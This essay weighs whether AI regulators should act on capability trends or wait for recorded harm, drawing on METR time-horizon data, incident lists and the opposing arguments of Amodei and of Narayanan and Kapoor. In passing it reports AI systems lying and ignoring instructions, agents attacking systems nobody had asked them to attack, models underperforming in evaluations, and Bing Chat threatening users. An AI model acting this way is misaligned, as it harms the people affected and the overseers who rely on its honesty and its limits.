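# When AI regulators should act on capability trends rather than recorded incidents

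## The question and the terms it needs

Governments can judge the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) from tests that measure how fast AI models' abilities are growing and from records of the harm AI has already done. Deciding whether to regulate is harder when the two disagree, as when a capability grows quickly but few harms have been recorded. A government that acts then restricts a useful technology based on a forecast, but if it waits, the first firm evidence of danger may be a serious harm.

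Computer security at the end of 2025 was a case of this kind. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best models' success rate rose that year from under 10% to almost 30% on a test of reproducing real software flaws with a working attack at the first attempt. Yet *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or credibly may have, has only 80 entries for 2025, worldwide. A regulator could have taken the higher success rate as a reason to control the models, or the 80 attacks as a reason to wait. The list gained a further 177 entries in 2026, up to 17 November, but that doesn't settle which response was right, because the list counts published reports and would also grow if more people looked for AI in cyberattacks.

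A **capability trend** is the measured growth over time in what AI models can do, extended forward to forecast later models. The best-known example uses the **time horizon**, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the horizon. METR pays experts to do software tasks, times them, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, the forecast for t months from now is h₀ × 2^(t/d).

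*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the headline figures as a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. If that trend continued for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold.

An **incident rate** is the number of recorded harms from AI per period or per unit of use. The hacking list shows an average of about 17 attacks a month in 2026, up from just under 7 in 2025. The rate per unit of use can fall even when the monthly rate rises. If attacks double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third, so it matters which rate someone quotes.

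Many published counts also include events that hurt nobody. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, logged more than 300 reports in July 2026, almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Those reports include cases of AI systems lying and ignoring instructions. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026) pointed out in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most of them are not known to have caused real-world harm. Some may be **near misses**, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses don't belong in an incident rate, but they are useful evidence, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, tracks AI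 "hazards" alongside incidents.

### From a new ability to a recorded harm

Five steps lie between the first kind of evidence and the second, and each takes time.

1. **A model gains an ability.** Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, so someone has to find out. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models altogether. Outsiders also start late: companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they release, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.
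2. **People get access.** A developer may hold a finished model back. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, recount. Users then need time to work a new tool into what they do, and presumably criminals do too.
3. **Someone misuses the model, or it fails.** Some failures wait for conditions that no test reproduced. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.
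4. **Harm follows.** A fraud victim loses money at once. Other harms build up slowly or spread thinly over many people.
5. **Someone records the harm.** A victim has to notice it, connect it to AI and tell somebody who keeps a record, and plenty of harms will drop out along the way.

Suppose these delays add up to a year. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then by the time a model's harms are recorded, the newest models can do tasks ten times as long. If it doubles once a year, they can do tasks twice as long. An incident rate therefore always describes older models, and the faster the time horizon grows, the less accurate that rate is for current ones.

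The same delay gives a regulator time to act if it watches something near the start of the chain. A test result can serve as an **early-warning indicator**, a measurement people watch because it tends to change before a harmful event. The indicator is imperfect because the later steps may not follow. A model may provide detailed information about pathogens, for example, to someone who cannot get the materials. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much such barriers still hold people back.

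### The evidence dilemma

These delays contribute to what Bengio and colleagues call the **evidence dilemma**. AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers may have to decide before they have it. If they act too early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

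Rules based on computing power show how an early measure can go wrong. Several current ones place duties on developers according to how much computation they used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training computation does not capture. But waiting also has a drawback, because major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. A government that starts drafting only when the evidence is conclusive adds those years to the time it spent waiting for evidence.

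The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity, whereas the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Some of the missing evidence doesn't exist yet because nobody knows how to test for the behaviour in question. Developers already have some of it, such as what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests. Waiting may help with the first kind, but a regulator could obtain the second by requiring disclosure, which it can do before taking any view on the risk itself.

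The danger of waiting depends a lot on whether capabilities arrive in jumps. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leapt suddenly, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) included that warning in its advice to the state. Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that progress does not usually involve large jumps while the inputs to it grow smoothly. The company therefore puts off addressing certain risks until more evidence is available, and expects to notice them before they arrive. The plan acknowledges that this argument depends on safety research speeding up alongside capabilities. The argument is also more reassuring for a developer than for a regulator, because a developer sees its own internal models first.

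### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each side of the dilemma corresponds to one way a warning can go wrong. Imagine a regulator that decides at the start of each month, for 200 months, whether to warn of a serious AI harm within that month. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful event | No harmful event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 8 (hits) | 19 (false alarms) | 27 |
| **No warning** | 2 (missed crises) | 171 (correct silences) | 173 |
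| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Three figures come out of this table:

- The **hit rate** is the share of harmful events that a warning preceded: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of quiet periods in which the regulator issued a warning: 19 out of 190, or 10%.
- The **false alarm ratio** is the share of warnings that no event followed: 19 out of 27, or about 70%.

People often confuse the last two because their names are nearly identical and both are calculated from the same 19 false alarms. The first step in telling them apart is the denominator, which is the number of quiet months for one and the number of warnings for the other. This regulator raises a false alarm in only 10% of quiet months, but 70% of its warnings are false alarms, so its supporters and critics can each cite an accurate figure.

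Even specialists confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a study of American tornado warnings, gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for 2003. That figure was the ratio, meaning that no tornado occurred for about three in four warnings. The correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), surveyed 26 meteorological articles that used the terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

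The gap between the two figures comes from the **base rate**, which is how often the event happens, before anyone consults an indicator. In the table it is 10 months in 200, or 5%. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate. Then

false alarm ratio = F(1 − b) / [F(1 − b) + Hb].

If H stays at 80% and F at 10% while b changes, the false alarm ratio is 11% when harmful events occur in half of all months and 93% when they occur in one month in a hundred. The indicator distinguishes dangerous months from quiet ones equally well in both cases. But when events are rare, there are so many quiet months that even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are events.

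Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging warnings of rare events, as a real example from 1884 shows. That year, Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for parts of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* gives the counts: 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. His false alarm ratio was 72%, but his false alarm rate was only 2.6% because the base rate was 1.8%. His accuracy on these counts was 96.6%, and a critic replied that anyone could reach 98.2% by always forecasting "no tornado". Similarly, the invented regulator is right in 89.5% of months and would have been right in 95% if it had never issued a warning, but it would then have missed all ten events.

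For the worst AI harms, there may be no past events from which to estimate a base rate, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If a disaster had an 8% chance of happening in any given month, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in three years. That calculation also assumes the risk is constant, which someone worried by a capability trend would dispute.

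The table also leaves out timing. **Lead time** is the time between a warning and the event it warns of, and a hit is useful only if the lead time is longer than the response takes. If five of the regulator's eight hits came too late to act on, the hit rate would still be 80%, but the regulator would have had a usable warning for only three of the ten events. A more sensitive indicator would catch more events but also raise more false alarms. Where to set the **threshold**, the value at which the regulator warns or acts, depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

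### Three grounds for action

When people argue about "acting on capabilities", they often mean two different things, and recorded harm is a third.

The first is an *extrapolated future capability*. No existing model has the ability, but the trend suggests that one soon will. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed 24. By early March, a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the 24-hour forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

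The second is a *capability already demonstrated*, meaning that testers have seen an existing model perform the task. The US government acted on this ground when it asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. Whether the ability carries over from tests to real-world conditions remains uncertain. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but that result alone is weak evidence of how many attacks will succeed. Tests can also understate a capability, since models sometimes underperform in evaluations.

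The third is *recorded harm*, where the event has already happened and any remaining doubt is usually about its cause. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 attacks since 2023 and grades 146 of them as confirmed uses of AI and the rest as strong or suspected cases.

The first two grounds can be hard to separate. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They had not demonstrated the dangerous ability, nor were they relying on a forecast about a later model. The distinction is still useful because an objection to one ground may not apply to the others. Cotra's wide error bars, for example, are a good reason to distrust a forecast for next year, but they don't affect the evidence that a model broke into a test system last week.

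There are three main views on which of these grounds should be enough. The first is that regulators should act on capability trends before much harm appears. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) supports part of this view, arguing that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. The second is that regulators should wait for observed harm, so that they regulate problems known to exist. The third is that regulators and developers should agree in advance on **if-then rules**, commitments to take a stated action if a stated indicator crosses a threshold.

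## The case for acting on capability trends

In 2026, the most prominent advocate of acting on trends was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He set out his position in three essays: *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Casper and colleagues, who are academics, had argued for part of the same view in February 2025.

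They ask for different things. In June Amodei wanted the law to treat the most advanced models roughly as it treats aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. By November he also wanted a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. Casper and colleagues mostly want companies to disclose more. But all of them think a regulator who waits for recorded harm will often act too late, and they give four reasons.

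### Laws take longer than models

Amodei writes that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of ...". The "country of geniuses" is his term for a data centre full of AI systems with expert-level abilities. Other legislatures are not obviously quicker. When Casper and colleagues surveyed them in February 2025, a Brazilian bill from 2023 had passed the senate but was not yet law, and a Canadian bill from 2022 had failed in committee.

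If a rule takes T months from first draft to taking effect, a capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time.

| Doubling time (d) | Rule takes 12 months | Rule takes 24 months | Rule takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 months** | 3.3 | 11 | 35 |
| **4 months** | 8 | 64 | 512 |

Both doubling times are realistic for METR's time horizon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time at about seven months (210 days) and the 2025 doubling time at about four and a half months (135 days). At the most recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 100 during a two-year delay.

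Suppose legislators start drafting a law now, when the best models have a horizon of about one working week, and it takes effect two years later. By then, the horizon would be 11 weeks at the slower rate, or 64 weeks at the faster rate, more than a year of skilled work.

The calculation assumes a fixed doubling time, but the doubling time has been shrinking. If it keeps shrinking, 64 is too low, and if progress stalls, even 11 may be too high. The calculation also treats larger multiples of the horizon as larger steps in ability, which is doubtful. A 64-fold longer horizon doesn't mean 64 times the ability, let alone 64 times the danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a human 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore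 much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The argument also assumes that a law's content stays fixed once it is drafted. A legislature can keep the law current by giving an agency the power to update the rules. An agency that already has this power might act within a month, and at a four-month doubling time the horizon grows by only 19% in a month. The argument is therefore a good reason to create powers early, but it gives much less support for using them early. For the worst risks, Amodei similarly recommends designing policy for the dangers now emerging and laying the foundations for a faster response to later ones.

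### The first incident may be the one that mattered

Waiting for harm before acting is reasonable when society can survive the first few harms and learn from them. Amodei compares current AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, all of which can kill many people if badly made. He thinks later systems may be more like weaponisable nuclear material, a threat to humanity as a whole. He worries more about severe biological risks than cyber risks because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse.

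Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. They say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth. Like other short clean records, nine successful flights prove little about safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each launch would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

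However, Casper and colleagues picked a case that ended in disaster. To know how much a warning should count against a clean record, we would also need to look at the launches that went ahead despite a warning and came back safely.

A near miss can strengthen the case for acting on capability trends. In his September essay, Amodei discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic, and he fears an internet-wide botnet (a network of hijacked computers) within a year. He treats the incident as evidence that AI agents can misbehave in this way and infers from the capability trend that the damage could grow.

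This reasoning applies only to harms that nobody can reverse or contain, so it doesn't justify early action against AI-written spam, for example. Early laws can also be hard to reverse, and Amodei acknowledges that legislation is much harder to adapt than a company's voluntary rules. But a legislature can repeal a bad testing requirement, with some difficulty, and it has no comparable remedy for an engineered pandemic.

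### A demand for proof favours whoever holds the evidence

The third argument is that regulators who wait for evidence may depend on industry to produce it. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies funded research that cast doubt on the risks, then said there was too little evidence to act. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run that company's campaign but later turned against it, concluding that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

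Casper and colleagues see the same conditions in AI. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That February, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents can lose them a court case. Casper and colleagues also found that a well-known article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry ties that it did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them.

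These arguments support a narrower conclusion than the tobacco story might suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but say that "the exact opposite applies to process regulation", because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

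This is a persuasive argument for disclosure but a weaker one for acting on trends. Smoking was already killing people when the tobacco companies asked for more proof, so the delay concealed an existing harm. With the worst AI risks, the harm may not have happened. A request for evidence also isn't wrong just because tobacco companies once made a similar one. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from an AI debate and which from the tobacco and climate disputes. The exercise shows that the wording is similar, but someone asking for evidence in good faith might use the same words.

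### Safeguards need time too

Even if a legislature could pass a perfect law overnight, developers might not know how to comply, because someone must first invent and test the safeguards. Amodei argues that this work is falling behind. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He believes that if developers had "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

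His proposals would gain much less time than that. In the November essay, he suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly better model before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

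Anthropic's own first step is smaller. It promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

People who accept the argument disagree about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, and that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The capability trend can't settle this disagreement, because it gives some indication of when dangerous models might arrive but not of how long the safeguards will take.

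### Why 2023 was too early

Amodei now wants to slow down, but he still thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 "made little sense back then". He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei writes that trying to solve their alignment problems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and test ways to prevent them.

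The June essay makes a similar point about legislation. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could already see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties while missing the main dangers. He says this has happened with the company's own voluntary safety policy. When Anthropic sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, minor items are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left off the list.

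Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules first, including California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, changed his mind about binding rules because, in his account, it showed that advanced AI poses real risks to cybersecurity.

On Amodei's account, regulators should act when a risk is clear enough to write a sensible rule about it, and when models are advanced enough for extra time to be useful. Neither condition requires recorded harm, but a trend line alone doesn't establish either one, since in both cases Amodei relies on what existing models have already done. Trends were enough for him to support disclosure, but he asked for binding rules only after a model had demonstrated the capability.

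This restraint is hard to reconcile with the argument about slow laws, because a legislature that starts when the risk is clear will finish years later. Amodei worried in June that the early government actions were "at least a year" behind AI's progress. At a four-month doubling time, a year's lag means an eightfold increase. Someone who wanted binding rules in 2023 could reply that this lag is a result of having waited. Amodei would presumably answer that a bad law from 2023 would not have reduced the risks of 2026, and his experience with Anthropic's own policy supports that.

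### The objection that the warners profit

Amodei runs a company that would have to obey the rules he proposes and might also gain from them. Days after the September essay, Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, pressed this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that the concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic. It already does much of the testing that it wants the law to require, so a new law would cost its rivals more.

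Karpf is especially doubtful about Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because a government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He expects evaluators on ordinary salaries to end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, goes further, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

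One reply is that the warnings have cost Anthropic money. Amodei made this argument in October to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine of the company's actions that seemed at odds with its message. Amodei pointed to the delayed release of Mythos, strict biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and support for state laws when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He agrees that these measures were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

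He also criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than nothing. By November, Amodei was saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, which states could exceed in most areas. That is a better position, but the draft supports Karpf's advice to look at the details.

A second reply is that people with no stake in Anthropic give the same warning, though the quality of this evidence varies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, as Reece (2026) notes in *Pacing the frontier*, but a large rival might also like rules that keep newcomers out. A 2026 open letter, described in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked for ways to pace development. It was signed by staff at several AI companies, but it has a similar weakness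 because the signatories included Amodei and other senior Anthropic figures. Casper and colleagues provide stronger evidence. So do Lifland and Häggström, who criticise Anthropic and want stricter limits than it does, which would be surprising if the danger were only a sales pitch.

The objection also affects some of the four arguments more than others. Anyone can check the sum 2^(T/d), no matter who proposes it, but outsiders depend on the company for claims about what unreleased models can do. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights a sentence in which Amodei concedes this. Amodei writes that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company can overstate a danger as well as hide one, so the argument about who holds the evidence applies to Anthropic's warnings too and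 gives regulators a reason to run their own tests.

Karpf does not want regulators to wait. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of his article, he says he is "all for slowing down", through strict government enforcement and liability for AI companies when their products hack websites. Liability works before harm occurs as well as after, since a company that expects a ruinous fine has a reason to be careful. It works less well for the harms in the second argument, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay. In November, Amodei argued that liability should stay at full strength alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it is vital but not enough on its own.

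## The case for waiting for observed harm

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for the opposite view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

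"Waiting" describes only part of what they want. They would have governments wait for evidence of harm before restricting what companies may build or release, but start immediately on defences, monitoring and reporting. In May 2026 they drew the line more exactly in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. An intervention is "extraordinary", in their sense, to the extent that it

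- restricts people because of harms that someone expects, rather than harms that have happened;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs, though precaution can still be warranted. They place voluntary testing before a model's release low on this scale and say it could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

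### Adoption is slower than invention

Capability trends measure the first stage of a long process. After someone invents a better AI method, companies have to build products with it, organisations have to decide to use those products, and then people have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks come from these later stages, each of which has its own speed limit.

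Self-driving cars are the main example of safety slowing the development of AI. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

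If AI enters important work slowly, regulators can observe its adoption and respond. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, agreed in 2026 that the US economy still looked as it would if AI were a normal technology. In November, Lee Vinsel's newsletter How to Think About Technology described people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

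But a slow start is weak evidence about what comes later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, argues that AI's impacts may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede a large exception, which is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganise itself around AI. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies much better to accidents and job losses than to cyberattacks.

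For cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the balance between offence and defence. Tools that automatically search software for flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions in computer security were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites. So the time to respond isn't guaranteed, and somebody has to create it by strengthening defences first.

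### Forecasts that a sceptic can reject

Their second argument is about what a government owes the people it restricts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict what people do because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. So someone who wants to restrict AI on the grounds that it has, say, a 10% chance of causing human extinction must be able to justify the 10%. They look at three ways to justify such an estimate.

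An insurer estimates a driver's risk of crashing from how often similar drivers, the **reference class**, have crashed. Human extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also work from a model. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from their size and frequency to large impacts they have never seen. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

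That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record in other fields) debate for months. The median expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

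Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it is hard to choose which forecaster to trust by track record. Suppose the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred.

1. F and G differ only on events with a probability below ε, which is one event in a hundred.
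2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score, a standard formula that rewards giving a high probability to what actually happens. Averaged over all events, the advantage is roughly ε².
3. Luck also affects the scores. Its effect on an average over N events shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
4. For F's advantage to show through the luck, N must be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts.

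The result depends on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and on the order of 100,000 questions would be enough, of which only about 1,000 would need to concern events rarer than 1%. A big tournament could therefore identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks in general. It could not show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI extinction, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

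A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that numerical forecasts at least make people accountable, since others can track who is usually right about AI progress. A reader raised a harder objection in a comment below the original essay, asking how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That principle is about legitimate government and doesn't show how large the danger is. Someone who thinks governments owe people protection from catastrophe as well as freedom may not accept it.

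This argument casts little doubt on capability trends themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results, because those events are common enough for forecasters to build up a track record. They doubt the inference from benchmark results to real-world effects. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that score is little evidence of whether it can practise law. Similarly, a trend toward longer time horizons doesn't establish the probability of a disaster, so a regulator who acts on the trend has to justify that probability separately.

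### What early rules can break

Amodei thinks a law written in 2023 would have missed the main dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that this can happen because rules need categories, which may be wrong or soon go out of date. A law might call all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk", although AI in those fields ranges from automated decisions about people to software that only reads scanned text. Or it might treat every decision without a human in the loop as fully automated. Companies would then have less reason to develop better kinds of oversight, since these would require the same paperwork as no oversight.

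Their historical example is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use it, so it put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. The example is selective, as Challenger was for the other side, but it shows that a government can be right about a danger (criminals do use encryption) and still be wrong to restrict the technology.

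Early rules can also entrench the leading companies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about "nonproliferation", which means using licences or bans on open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) to limit who can obtain powerful AI. If only a few firms may offer advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran it. Safety research would suffer too, because only those firms' employees would have full access to the best models.

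In exchange, they estimate, governments would gain a few months at most before similar abilities became widely available. Nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent. Governments trying to stop these abilities from spreading would need ever stricter measures. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, also argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

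Companies with money at stake make the same case. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, and more than 100 companies signed it. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so Karpf's question about who profits applies to this letter too.

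Free-market critics have objected to how the government acted in 2026 as much as to the restrictions themselves. That June, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later, after the company agreed to new security commitments. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects that the department "strong-armed Anthropic into changing its safety protocols, ending an era". In that era, as Narayanan and Kapoor had put it a year earlier, the United States preferred to regulate only after known harms or market failures.

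### Failures show what to fix

Regulators who wait can learn from what goes wrong instead of guessing which design or company will be dangerous. US regulators of self-driving cars set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety was part of the reason in both cases.

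Supporters of waiting for observed harm cite aviation as a precedent. In the early 20th century, companies in aviation and several other industries competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Aviation regulators now hold AI to existing standards. Crashes are also unusually informative, because investigators can often identify the part or procedure that failed, and regulators can then order every airline to fix it.

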